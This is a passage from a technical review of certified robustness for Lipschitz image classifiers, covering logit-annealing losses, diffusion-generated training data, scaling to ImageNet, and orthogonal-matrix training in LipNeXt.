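where P is the probability of a wrong prediction on new images. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions that a network can represent are able to match random signs. For a Lipschitz network, R is at most L/τ times the average length of an input image. A small Lipschitz constant or a demand for large margins makes this limit smaller, and a smaller R raises the floor under the training loss.

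The theorem is weaker support than it may seem. It rearranges a standard bound on test error, and implies that a network with little capacity can't do much better on training images than on new ones. The inequality would still allow such a network to have large margins throughout if it made few errors on new images. The limit on R is also far too loose to matter. A CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 30, so the limit is about 50 for L = 1 and τ = 0.6, but R can never exceed one half for a loss between 0 and 1.

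The training runs that Lai and colleagues plot are more convincing evidence. No training image in them had a margin above 2.0, even with more weight on certificate regularization.

They have three objections to that regularization. The term switches on abruptly when an image becomes correctly classified, which makes the gradient jump and training less stable. Images with very confident predictions dominate the gradient. Networks also tend to lose clean accuracy as their margins grow. The second objection rests on a plot in which the gradient goes to infinity as the correct class's probability approaches 1. That is partly an effect of plotting against probability, because the term's gradient with respect to the scores is constant. Even so, the term adds the same gradient for an image with a huge margin as for one that is barely correct, while the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the margin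 grows.

Logit annealing reduces the push on images with large margins:

loss = −T · (1 − pₜ)^β · log pₜ, with p = softmax((f − ξ·y)/T).

With β = 0, this is the loss of Prach and Lampert, with offset ξ and temperature T. The new factor, (1 − pₜ)^β, comes from the focal loss used in object detection. Lai and colleagues chose T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, these values make the factor 0.71 at a margin of zero, 0.49 at 0.6, 0.31 at 1 and 0.03 at 2, so the damping is gentle over the range of margins that these networks reach.

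In a small BRO network, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 1.3 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 1.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The gain over certificate regularization was smaller, ranging from zero to 1.1 points across 16 comparisons using SOC, LOT and BRO layers on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Certified radii on CIFAR-100 are consistent with logit annealing spreading margin more evenly. The median radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization also had the largest variance, 0.100 compared with 0.080 for logit annealing, because it gave some images very large radii.

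The annealing factor's contribution is less clear. When Lai and colleagues varied its exponent β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%. At 108/255 it fell from 17.2% to 16.1%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. So β mostly shifts the balance between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at large radii. They didn't report a test with β = 0, so the older offset and temperature may account for much of the gain over cross-entropy.

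### Moving along the trade-off and improving it

Brau and colleagues call these losses "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget". Some changes only reallocate that budget. AOL, for example, gains as much accuracy at radius 108/255 as it loses on clean images. A loss is a stronger improvement if it raises accuracy at one radius without lowering it at any other, or if it gives more certified accuracy than a retuned offset would at the same clean accuracy.

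The small AOL network's results at its two middle settings, target radii of 1/4 and 1, allow a rough comparison. Interpolating between them to a clean accuracy of 77.0% gives certified accuracies of about 63.0%, 48.0% and 33.9% at the three usual radii. The 20-layer SOC network with the Householder activation and plain cross-entropy has the same clean accuracy, but its certified accuracies are one to three points lower. With certificate regularization, its clean accuracy is 76.3% and its certified accuracies are 62.6%, 48.7% and 36.0%, close to the interpolated values of 62.9%, 48.8% and 35.3%. The architectures differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that plain cross-entropy lost a few points of certified accuracy, that certificate regularization recovered them, and that a well-chosen offset would have done so too.

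The changes in accuracy from logit annealing in larger networks are as follows, in percentage points. CHORD LiResNet and BRONet already used EMMA or a similar penalty where they needed one, so these gains are in addition to any from that penalty.

| Network | Dataset | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 37 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | no | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
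| BRONet, 68 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | no | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| CHORD LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | yes | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | CIFAR-100 | no | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| BRONet, 75 million parameters | Tiny-ImageNet | no | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| CHORD LiResNet | ImageNet | no | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| CHORD LiResNet | ImageNet | yes | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

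On CIFAR-10, logit annealing shifted BRONet towards clean accuracy and CHORD LiResNet towards certified accuracy at larger radii, with little net improvement for either. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their results at 108/255 are less consistent, and that they tuned the loss on small CIFAR-100 networks, so its settings may not suit other models. On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, every accuracy figure rose, so the loss did more than shift the models along that trade-off. Lipschitz networks have the most trouble fitting the training images on these two datasets, so the results are consistent with the capacity argument, though the theorem gives that argument little support.

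## How much did generated images and longer training add?

On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, adding generated images to the training set raised certified accuracy by two to nine percentage points, depending on the network. The largest of these gains is more than the combined gain from better layers and better loss functions. Longer training on the 50,000 real images alone added almost nothing. When the training set included generated images, three times as much training added about 1.3 points on average.

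### Making and mixing the images

The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Researchers train it on the same 50,000 labeled images as the classifier, so they can request a class, such as frog or truck, and use that class as the new image's label. Some of these labels are wrong because the image doesn't always match the request.

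Hu and colleagues point out in the LiResNet paper that such a generator is trained only on the training set, so its images add no outside data and can't leak the test images. They tried the method because it had already improved adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to fool it.

The classifier trains on batches that mix real and generated images. For CHORD LiResNet, Hu and colleagues used batches of 1,024, with 256 real images and 768 generated ones. Other researchers keep each pass, or epoch, at 50,000 images and draw 15,000 of them from the real set and 35,000 from the generated set. A pass then takes no more computation than a pass over the real set alone. But over 2,400 passes, the network trains on each real image about 720 times instead of 2,400, and on each of a million generated images about 84 times.

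### Gains across designs, sizes and training lengths

The broadest study of the method is *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), by Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues. They used four network designs from earlier papers. LOT and LiResNet certify against Euclidean changes, while ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet certify against changes of up to 8/255 in every value of the image.

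The generated images came from a diffusion model that another group had trained on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training. Altstidl and colleagues tried seven amounts, from 50,000 to 10 million images. They trained LOT networks of three depths for 200, 400 and 600 passes, and LiResNets of four sizes for 800, 1,600 and 2,400 passes. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 for the shortest and longest training. Each figure with generated images is the best of three runs, which used 1, 5 and 10 million images respectively.

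| Network | Real only, shortest | Real only, longest | With generated, shortest | With generated, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, 10 layers | 63.5 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| LOT, 20 layers | 63.4 | 63.6 | 67.0 | 68.7 |
| LOT, 40 layers | 64.5 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| LiResNet, 6 blocks, 128 channels | 63.4 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 66.6 |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, 128 channels | 64.3 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
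| LiResNet, 18 blocks, 128 channels | 64.8 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 67.6 |
| LiResNet, 18 blocks, 256 channels | 65.1 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 68.1 |

Generated images raised certified accuracy by at least 1.8 points in all 21 combinations of design, size and training length. With the longest training, they added four to five points for LOT and two to three for LiResNet. Clean accuracy also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4% for the 40-layer LOT network. On CIFAR-100, the largest LOT network gained 3.6 points of certified accuracy and the largest LiResNet gained 2.5.

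Altstidl and colleagues ran each setting only once, because the whole study already took about 5,000 GPU hours. They estimate that a new random seed or a small change to the learning-rate schedule can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. Shifts of that size are too small to explain the gains, but they make the finer differences between rows unreliable. Their largest LiResNet reached 65.2% certified accuracy on real images, whereas Hu and colleagues had earlier reached 66.6% with the same depth and width.

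LiResNet was ahead of LOT on real images alone, but LOT was ahead with generated images. A ranking of layers based only on real images may therefore not hold for networks trained with generated ones, as is now common.

### Training length alone

Tripling the number of passes over real images changed certified accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 points, or +0.3 on average. The smallest LiResNet gained the most, and the largest networks of both designs gained almost nothing. With generated images, the same increase added 0.8 to 1.9 points. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that the number of passes had the most consistent effect of all the settings they varied when training included generated images.

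Even the shortest training runs for these networks made at least 200 passes, so the comparison is weak evidence about much shorter training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) varied the computation over a wider range while keeping the dataset fixed. Accuracy rose at first and then flattened for all three kinds of model tested.

A plausible reason is that once a network has trained on the same images many times, another pass teaches it little that applies to new ones. A large generated set lets the network train for longer before it reaches that point.

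### How many images are enough

Using more than a million generated images hardly helped. For the two Euclidean designs, the better of the runs with 5 and 10 million images was never more than 0.43 points ahead of the run with 1 million. One of the two larger sets came first in 18 of the 21 comparisons, but 14 would be expected by chance, because two of the three runs in each comparison used a larger set.

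*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that a million images was not the best amount in most cases. The later version gives the same accuracies but describes the differences as mostly negligible, which fits the data better.

By contrast, Altstidl and colleagues cite two adversarially trained networks that gained about 2.5 points of accuracy under attack when the generated set grew from 1 million to 100 million images. Generated images don't raise certified accuracy in every kind of certified training. Altstidl and colleagues also tried a method that certifies by tracking the range of outputs each layer can produce, without a Lipschitz constant. With 10 million generated images, its clean accuracy rose from 54% to 95%, but its certified accuracy fell from 35% to zero.

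### The generalization gap

A network's generalization gap is its accuracy on training images minus its accuracy on test images. A large gap is a sign of overfitting. Altstidl and colleagues measured the gap in clean accuracy before and after adding generated images, and found that certified accuracy rose most where the gap shrank most. The slope of this relationship was similar for three of the four designs, but each design had its own starting level. Predicting a design's further gains therefore requires at least one trained network of that design.

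In the 2023 version, Altstidl and colleagues stated the finding more usefully, calling the original network's gap a good predictor of the gain. With enough generated images, the gap almost disappears, so its reduction is about as large as the original gap and the two statements mean nearly the same thing.

An experiment with SortNet comes closer than this correlation to proving that overfitting held the networks back, because it changed the amount of overfitting directly. SortNet normally uses dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. Removing dropout widened the gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy on real images from 39.7% to 37.4%. Adding generated images raised certified accuracy by 4.3 points without dropout and 1.6 points with it, leaving the version without dropout slightly ahead.

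### Which test images gained a certificate

Altstidl and colleagues also compared which test images were certified by the best 40-layer LOT network trained on real images and the best one trained with generated images. The second network certified 698 images that the first did not, but did not certify 246 that the first did. The net gain was 452 of the 10,000 test images.

Of the 698 newly certified images, the first network had already labeled 573 correctly, but with too small a margin to certify them. It had mislabeled the other 125. Another 478 images went from a wrong label to a correct one, but their margins were still too small for a certificate.

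The distribution of certified radii looks almost the same for both networks because newly correct images enter it at small radii while others move to larger radii. Most of LOT's net gain, 352 of 452 images, came from images that both networks label correctly, although Altstidl and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalization on clean images.

### Generator, filter and mixture

The CHORD LiResNet paper has the most detailed test of how to prepare and mix the images. Hu and colleagues compared two diffusion models, IDDPM and the newer EDM. EDM's CIFAR-10 images have an FID of 1.79, compared with 3.27 for IDDPM's. FID is a standard measure of image quality, and lower is better. Hu and colleagues also tried removing doubtful images and changing the proportion of real to generated images in each batch. The table gives CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255.

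| Generator | Filter | Real to generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | no | 1:1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | yes | 1:1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | no | 1:1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | yes | 1:1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | yes | 1:2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | yes | 1:3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | yes | generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Generated images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.9 points. Of these, 6.4 came from using the older generator with no filter and equal numbers of real and generated images. Switching to the better generator added 0.5 points, filtering the images added 0.4, and increasing the share of generated images added 1.6. Accuracy was still rising at a 1:3 ratio of real to generated images. Hu and colleagues report no results between that ratio and generated images alone, so the best mixture may contain a smaller share of real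 images. In the experiments of Altstidl and colleagues, certified accuracy levelled off when about 70% of each batch was generated, close to the 75% in the 1:3 mixture.

Training only on generated images gave a result 6.2 points higher than training only on real ones. Altstidl and colleagues also found that generated images did better in both designs they tested this way. This is surprising because the generator's only information about CIFAR-10 came from those same real images. But removing the real images from the best mixture lowered CHORD LiResNet's result by 2.7 points.

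Hu and colleagues filtered the generated images with a classifier that other researchers had pretrained on 940 million outside images. They trained only its last layer on the target dataset, used it to score how well each generated image matched its label, and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. CHORD LiResNet's training set therefore depends indirectly on outside data, although the image generator does not.

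Filtering the generated images added only 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, so it had little effect on the headline result. It added 1.1 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, which Hu and colleagues explain by noting that a generator more often produces images that don't match their labels when there are a hundred classes.

Later records partly share this dependence. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on the generated images released with CHORD LiResNet, and Lai and colleagues used that release and one other for BRONet. Lai and colleagues describe the generated CIFAR-10 set as 4 million filtered images, but Prach and Lampert write that CHORD LiResNet trained with 1 million. If the saturation that Altstidl and colleagues found applies here, the difference hardly matters.

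### Data and capacity together

Generated images helped CHORD LiResNet, which has added dense layers, about twice as much as they helped LiResNet. The table compares the two networks at 36/255, both trained with images from the older generator.

| Network | Real images only | With generated images | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 66.9 | 70.0 | 3.1 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 69.2 | 75.6 | 6.4 |
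| Gain from architecture | 2.3 | 5.6 | |

On their own, the data change adds 3.1 points to LiResNet's 66.9% and the architecture change adds 2.3. If these gains simply added together, LiResNet would reach 72.3% with both changes. It actually reaches 75.6%, so 3.3 points appear only when both changes are present. Crediting architecture with 5.6 points and data with 6.4 would count those 3.3 points twice.

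The comparison is weaker because the 66.9% comes from the LiResNet paper and the other three figures come from the CHORD LiResNet paper. CHORD LiResNet was also trained with a larger target radius, which probably lowered its accuracy at 36/255. If accuracy fell equally with and without generated images, the new architecture is more useful than it looks, but the 3.3-point interaction is unchanged. If accuracy fell more when training used only real images, the true interaction is smaller. Using Lai and colleagues' figure of 69.8% for CHORD LiResNet on real images reduces it to 2.7 points.

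Altstidl and colleagues trained LiResNets of different sizes with and without generated images, which allows a comparison within a single study. After the longest training, the largest was 1.1 points ahead of the smallest with real images alone and 1.5 points ahead with generated ones added. The gap also widened with generated images here, but the change is within the noise. None of these LiResNets had CHORD's large dense layers, which may be the kind of capacity that benefits most from extra data.

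### Larger gains at larger radii

Lai and colleagues trained CHORD LiResNet and BRONet with and without generated images, and Hu and colleagues did the same with the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. The table gives the change in CIFAR-10 accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | +6.0 | +8.3 | +9.8 | +10.2 |
| BRONet | +5.6 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +12.0 |
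| LipNeXt | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |

In all three networks, certified accuracy at radius 108/255 rose by at least about twice as much as clean accuracy. Generated images therefore avoid the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy that comes with loss functions favouring large margins.

### What each doubling of the data adds

Generated images differ from real ones in quality and difficulty, so adding them doesn't separate out the effect of quantity. Prach and Lampert measured that effect by training on random subsets of the real CIFAR-10 images. They kept total computation the same, so a network with half as many images made twice as many passes over them. The 1-Lipschitz networks were a convolutional network and an eight-layer dense network, built with CPL or AOL layers. They tuned only the peak learning rate.

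On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The curve of accuracy against training set size was almost flat for the smallest subsets of CIFAR-100, and it flattened at high accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Prach and Lampert therefore expect an S-shaped curve overall, with CIFAR-10 currently on the steep middle part. Networks with and without convolutions performed similarly after long training, although convolutions help greatly in ordinary image classification.

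This allows a rough comparison between generated and real images. CHORD LiResNet's gain of 8.9 points corresponds to 1.8 doublings of the real training set, from 50,000 to about 170,000 images. The largest LOT network's gain of 4.7 points corresponds to slightly less than one doubling. Adding a million real images would be more than four doublings, and at the same rate would add over 20 points. These estimates assume that the rate holds for other networks and for larger datasets, but CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to test the latter.

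Prach and Lampert added up to a million generated images to the training data. Accuracy kept rising as they added more, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. They suggest this is partly because generated images are of lower quality. The test also favoured larger training sets, because every network made 3,000 passes over its set, so more images meant more computation.

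Why would accuracy grow with the logarithm of the number of images? Prach and Lampert offer a simple argument. Suppose the prediction for a test image depends on a fixed number of the most similar training images. The nth training image then has a chance of about c/n of joining that group, for some constant c. Adding up these chances as the training set grows from n₁ to n₂ gives about

c · ln(n₂/n₁),

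which is the same for every doubling.

Each time the CIFAR-10 training set doubles, an image's nearest neighbour in the set gets only about 2.4% closer. This measured rate implies that the images vary in about 28 independent ways. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10³¹ training images to bring that neighbour within a distance of about 1. Neural networks need far fewer because they can generalize beyond near copies.

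### Why robustness needs more data

Prach and Lampert also proved that robust classification can need far more data than ordinary classification, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. In their example, an input has many large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate. A random rule assigns a label to each combination of the large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate always matches that label. An ordinary classifier can read the tiny coordinate and be right every time. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a very small change, so a robust classifier has to learn the random rule, and it can only guess the labels of combinations missing from the training data. With n training examples and about log₂ n + 7 coordinates, the training set covers at most 1/64 of the combinations, so average robust accuracy is below 51%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

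As in the example, faint patterns in CIFAR-10 images can reveal their class, although real images don't follow random rules. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 512 contain 98% of the variation. An ordinary network given only the remaining components, which contain 2% of the variation, classified 85% of the test images correctly. Changes too small to matter to a person can erase such faint patterns, so a robust classifier can't rely on them.

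The strongest components were much less helpful. The first 16 contain 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network given only these reached 43% test accuracy. When Prach and Lampert added the faint components but left out those in between, the ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy, while the 1-Lipschitz network reached only 35% certified accuracy. The same design reached 62% certified accuracy with all components. Much of the information a robust classifier needs is therefore in the components of intermediate strength.

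### Easier images or less overfitting?

Hu and colleagues explain the benefit of generated images differently. They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to fit its training set and uses much of what it has on outliers and images close to the class boundary. Generated images are easier on average, judging by the faster rise in training accuracy on them, so mixing them in reduces the share of hard images and leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. Ordinary classifiers, they say, have spare capacity and can lose accuracy when generated images greatly outnumber real ones.

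Alternatively, Lipschitz networks may overfit a training set of 50,000 images, and more images may reduce the overfitting. Most of the evidence supports this explanation. If capacity were the main limit, easier images should help small networks most, but CHORD LiResNet gained twice as much as the smaller LiResNet. SortNet gained more without dropout than with it. Extra training helped only when there were new images. In the subset experiment, the added images were real and no easier than the others, yet each doubling brought a large gain.

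Prach and Lampert tested the capacity claim by trying to make 1-Lipschitz networks overfit. They removed the random crops and flips that normally vary the training images, set the loss to demand large margins and trained for 3,000 passes over the data. A dense network then certified almost every training image even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on the test images. The gap remained in more normal training with crops and flips, where a convolutional network certified 93% of the training images and 62% of the test images at a radius of 36/255.

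Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet couldn't overfit CIFAR-10. Training length may partly explain the disagreement with Prach and Lampert, who note that robust overfitting takes a large number of epochs. The two groups also used different layers and losses.

The term "robust overfitting" also covers two different observations. In adversarial training, accuracy under attack often peaks and then declines as training continues. Altstidl and colleagues looked for this decline in their certified networks and found that accuracy after the last training pass was always within 0.5 points of the best pass, with or without generated images. Hu and colleagues use the term for LipNeXt's loss of certified accuracy as the network grows, while clean accuracy continues to rise. Both results can hold because a network can have a wide gap between training and test accuracy without its test accuracy falling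 between passes. LipNeXt is also much larger than the networks Altstidl and colleagues tested.

Network capacity becomes a limit once there is enough data. Prach and Lampert stress that their networks have enough capacity for 50,000 images, but not for a much larger set. In both scaling studies, the gains faded when the data grew but the network stayed the same size. When its training set included generated images, LipNeXt kept improving as the network grew.

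## How did certification reach ImageNet, and what did billion-parameter networks add?

Certification reached ImageNet in 2023, when LiResNet certified 35.0% of the validation images at radius 36/255. Its norm penalty needs far less memory than the orthogonal convolutions that other groups were using. Generated images, a new loss and better layers raised certified accuracy to 40.7% by 2025, in a network of about the same size. LipNeXt reached 41.2% in 2026 with two billion parameters and no generated images. Going from one to two billion parameters added about one point, so larger networks still help, but each further point takes a large increase in size.

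### Why ImageNet came late

In *Scaling in Depth* (2023), the first version of the LiResNet paper, Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced what they believe was the first deterministic certificate for ImageNet. They see no theoretical reason why earlier methods could not have produced one. The obstacle was the computation needed to train on images with 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images.

Orthogonal convolutions that work in the Fourier domain need a separate matrix for every frequency, and an s×s image has s² frequencies. Lai and colleagues estimate that a Cayley layer with c channels must store about 1.5·s²c² numbers to build its weights. For 64 channels, this is about 6 million at 32×32 pixels and 308 million at 224×224. LOT also keeps the intermediate results of its Newton steps, so with ten steps it needs about 8 billion numbers at 224×224. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 64 channels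 has 37,000 weights at any image size. SOC avoids the Fourier domain, but it must store a full set of feature maps for every term of its series.

Local bounds, which Local-Lip Net uses, also take a lot of time and memory, because each image needs a new bound in every pass over the data.

Randomized smoothing already worked on ImageNet, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Certifying one image can also take 100,000 runs of the network, so papers on the method usually certified only 1% or 2% of the validation images. LiResNet certified all 50,000 in less than a minute.

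### The first ImageNet network

The norm penalty takes little compute because it doesn't construct an orthogonal matrix. The power method passes a single vector through each layer, regardless of batch size.

LiResNet's first layer also helps by cutting the 224×224 image into patches of 14×14 pixels and converting each patch into one vector. This leaves a 16×16 feature map, the same size as on CIFAR-10, which the 12 linear residual blocks then process. Each vector has 588 values, as many as a patch with three colours, so the conversion doesn't have to discard any information. Hu and colleagues trained the network for 400 passes over the data on eight A100 processors.

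The patches would also have made orthogonal convolutions less computationally demanding. By the same formula, a Cayley layer at 16×16 with 588 channels would need about 130 million numbers, less than half of what it would need at full resolution with only 64 channels. Orthogonal convolutions were therefore a possible alternative to the norm penalty for reaching ImageNet, and BRONet later used them there with 588 channels.

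The first version of the paper reported a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1, and the published version reported 35.0% at 36/255. Hu and colleagues had chosen the larger radius by scaling the CIFAR-10 radius with the width of the image:

(36/255) · (224/32) ≈ 1.

If an attacker spreads the change evenly, this allows the same change per pixel value on both datasets. The usual radius of 36/255 allows only a seventh as much change per pixel value on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, which makes it a much easier test on ImageNet.

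### The number of classes

ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10. To measure the effect, Hu and colleagues put the 1,000 classes in random order and trained a LiResNet on the first 100, the first 200 and so on, up to all 1,000. They used the EMMA loss and certified at radius 1. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on each set of classes with ordinary cross-entropy, without trying to make it robust.

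Going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 10%, and the robust network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30% each. If these are percentage points, the robust network certified roughly 44% of the images with 100 classes, three times the share it certified on the full dataset.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the space a certificate needs. Regions with different labels must be at least 2ε apart wherever the network certifies images, and this becomes harder as the number of boundaries grows. A Lipschitz network can't separate two similar dog breeds with a very steep change in its scores, as an ordinary network can. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because each added class came with its own training images.

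The labels may cause some of the difficulty. Hu and colleagues point out that ImageNet has mislabeled images and many images with several objects, for which a single robust label may not make sense. They suggest other goals, such as certifying that the correct class stays among the top few predictions. But faulty labels also hurt the ordinary network, so they alone don't explain why the robust one lost so much more.

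### Generated images and BRONet

CHORD LiResNet, which adds orthogonal dense layers, set the next record, 38.3% at 36/255. Hu and colleagues also added 2 million generated images to the training data, and reported only the combined gain of 3.3 points from the two changes. They had left generated images out of the first ImageNet experiment because earlier work on adversarial training had found diminishing returns from them on that dataset.

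Later results from Lai and colleagues suggest that the images were responsible for nearly all of the gain. When they retrained CHORD LiResNet on real images alone, it certified 35.3%, only 0.3 points more than the original LiResNet. They also made 2 million images of their own with a newer diffusion model, and tested three networks with and without them at radius 36/255:

| Network | Real images only | With generated images | Gain |
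|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 35.3 | 38.4 | 3.1 |
| CHORD LiResNet with logit annealing | 36.6 | 39.4 | 2.8 |
| BRONet with logit annealing | 37.6 | 40.7 | 3.1 |

The gains from generated images on ImageNet are less than half as large as the same networks' gains on CIFAR-10. One would expect this if accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of images, because two million generated images make ImageNet's training set 2.6 times as large, while one million make CIFAR-10's 21 times as large.

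Besides the new loss and the BRO convolutions, a fixed pooling step contributed to BRONet's lead over CHORD LiResNet on real images. It replaced a learned layer that shrinks the feature map, raising certified accuracy by 0.5 points and clean accuracy by 1 point. For each channel, the step outputs the Euclidean length of the values in a patch. The pooled map has the same total length as the original, so the step doesn't weaken the signal as a learned layer with fewer outputs than inputs can.

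The ImageNet version of BRONet has 14 convolutional layers after the first, and the first six of these still use the norm penalty instead of being orthogonal. Lai and colleagues found that training benefited from looser control in the early layers.

### Why self-attention resists a bound

The networks described so far have fewer than 100 million parameters. In ordinary machine learning, much larger networks are usually transformers, but self-attention, the transformer's central operation, has no Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues note that it is the exception among standard layers.

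Self-attention replaces the vector at each position of an image with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights come from a softmax over inner products between the vectors. A change in the input therefore changes both the vectors being averaged and their weights, and the change in weights can make the output arbitrarily sensitive to the input.

A small example shows this. Suppose three positions hold the single numbers x, a and −a, and the first position gives each number v a weight proportional to exp(x·v). When x is zero, all the weights are equal and the average is zero. If x rises slightly, weight moves from −a to a, and the average changes at a rate of

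(2a² + 1)/3.

The rate is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and more than 6,600 for a = 100. A convolution, by contrast, has the same slopes for every input. Pixel values have a limited range, so a finite bound exists for real images, but it can be very large, and the bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for all its layers.

Transformers also use layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard spread. If a vector's values are almost equal, this magnifies their differences enormously. Removing the normalization avoids this but can seriously reduce accuracy.

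Hu and colleagues tested two substitutes for standard self-attention in a transformer with 12 layers and 256 channels. One was OLSA, a form of self-attention that other researchers had modified to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The other was a spatial MLP, which mixes positions with fixed weights. With otherwise identical layers, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 was 56.6% with OLSA and 62.6% with the spatial MLP. On CIFAR-100 it was 28.4% and 33.7%.

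Hu and colleagues think that these transformers fall short of LiResNet because the known bounds for modified attention are loose, while the norm of a convolution is easy to compute accurately. The ranking fits this explanation, because the spatial MLP is linear and its norm is also easy to compute. But its weights don't depend on the image, so it lacks the property that distinguishes attention from convolution.

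Later designs kept the transformer's layout but dropped attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) starts from ShiftViT, a vision transformer that mixes positions by shifting some channels to neighbouring positions. A shift has no parameters and can't stretch distances, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The paper adapts the rest of the network to allow a tight bound and trains it with the EMMA loss. Its conclusion calls its AutoAttack results certified robustness scores, but AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, so these results are accuracies under attack and aren't comparable with other networks' certified accuracies.

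### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, also uses shifts to mix positions, but in much larger networks. To make this computationally practical, they changed how training handles orthogonal matrices.

Where earlier layers rebuild each orthogonal matrix from free parameters, LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself. An ordinary gradient step would add something to X and make it slightly non-orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead multiply it by a small rotation:

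X ← X · exp(A).

In plain gradient descent, A is a small negative multiple of XᵀG − GᵀX, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X. A is skew-symmetric, so exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is its product with the orthogonal matrix X. Training therefore keeps X within the set of orthogonal matrices, called the orthogonal manifold. LipNeXt uses a version of this update for Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

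The matrix exponential is expensive to compute exactly, but A is small when the learning rate is low, and large networks need low learning rates. Hu and colleagues therefore use only the first terms of the series. If the norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, they compute

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2.

They add the cubic term for norms up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term for norms up to 1. For larger norms, they compute the full exponential. With the short series, an update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. SOC can't reduce computation as much because it takes the exponential of a whole weight matrix, whose norm isn't small. However, a wider matrix has more entries, which raises the norm of A, so the reduction depends on the learning rate falling as networks grow.

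Because the series is cut short, the formula above stretches vectors slightly, by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8 for a rotation by an angle θ. At the largest angle that the threshold allows for a single rotation, the stretch is two parts in ten million, but 10,000 such steps in the same direction would add up to 0.2%. Hu and colleagues therefore replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass over the data. They do this by computing the singular values of X and setting them all to 1, which is slow, but doing it once per pass is enough.

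LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a technique that steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to an earlier position. The average of two orthogonal matrices usually isn't orthogonal (the average of I and −I, for example, is zero), so LipNeXt instead adds up the matrices A from the last few steps, halves the sum, and applies its exponential to the earlier matrix.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

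Each LipNeXt block multiplies the vector at every position by orthogonal matrices, which mixes the channels but not the positions. To mix positions, it shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, with equal shares going left, right, up and down, and leaves the rest in place. Values shifted off one edge of the map re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges values and preserves length exactly.

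Hu and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. Under this theorem, such a convolution preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with that kernel only shifts the channel and perhaps reverses its sign.

To preserve length, a kernel has to be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. A one-row kernel that is small compared with the image can't meet this condition if it has two or more nonzero entries. At some shift, the only nonzero entries that overlap are the last one in the kernel and the first one in the copy. The inner product is then the product of these two entries, which isn't zero. A similar argument works in two dimensions.

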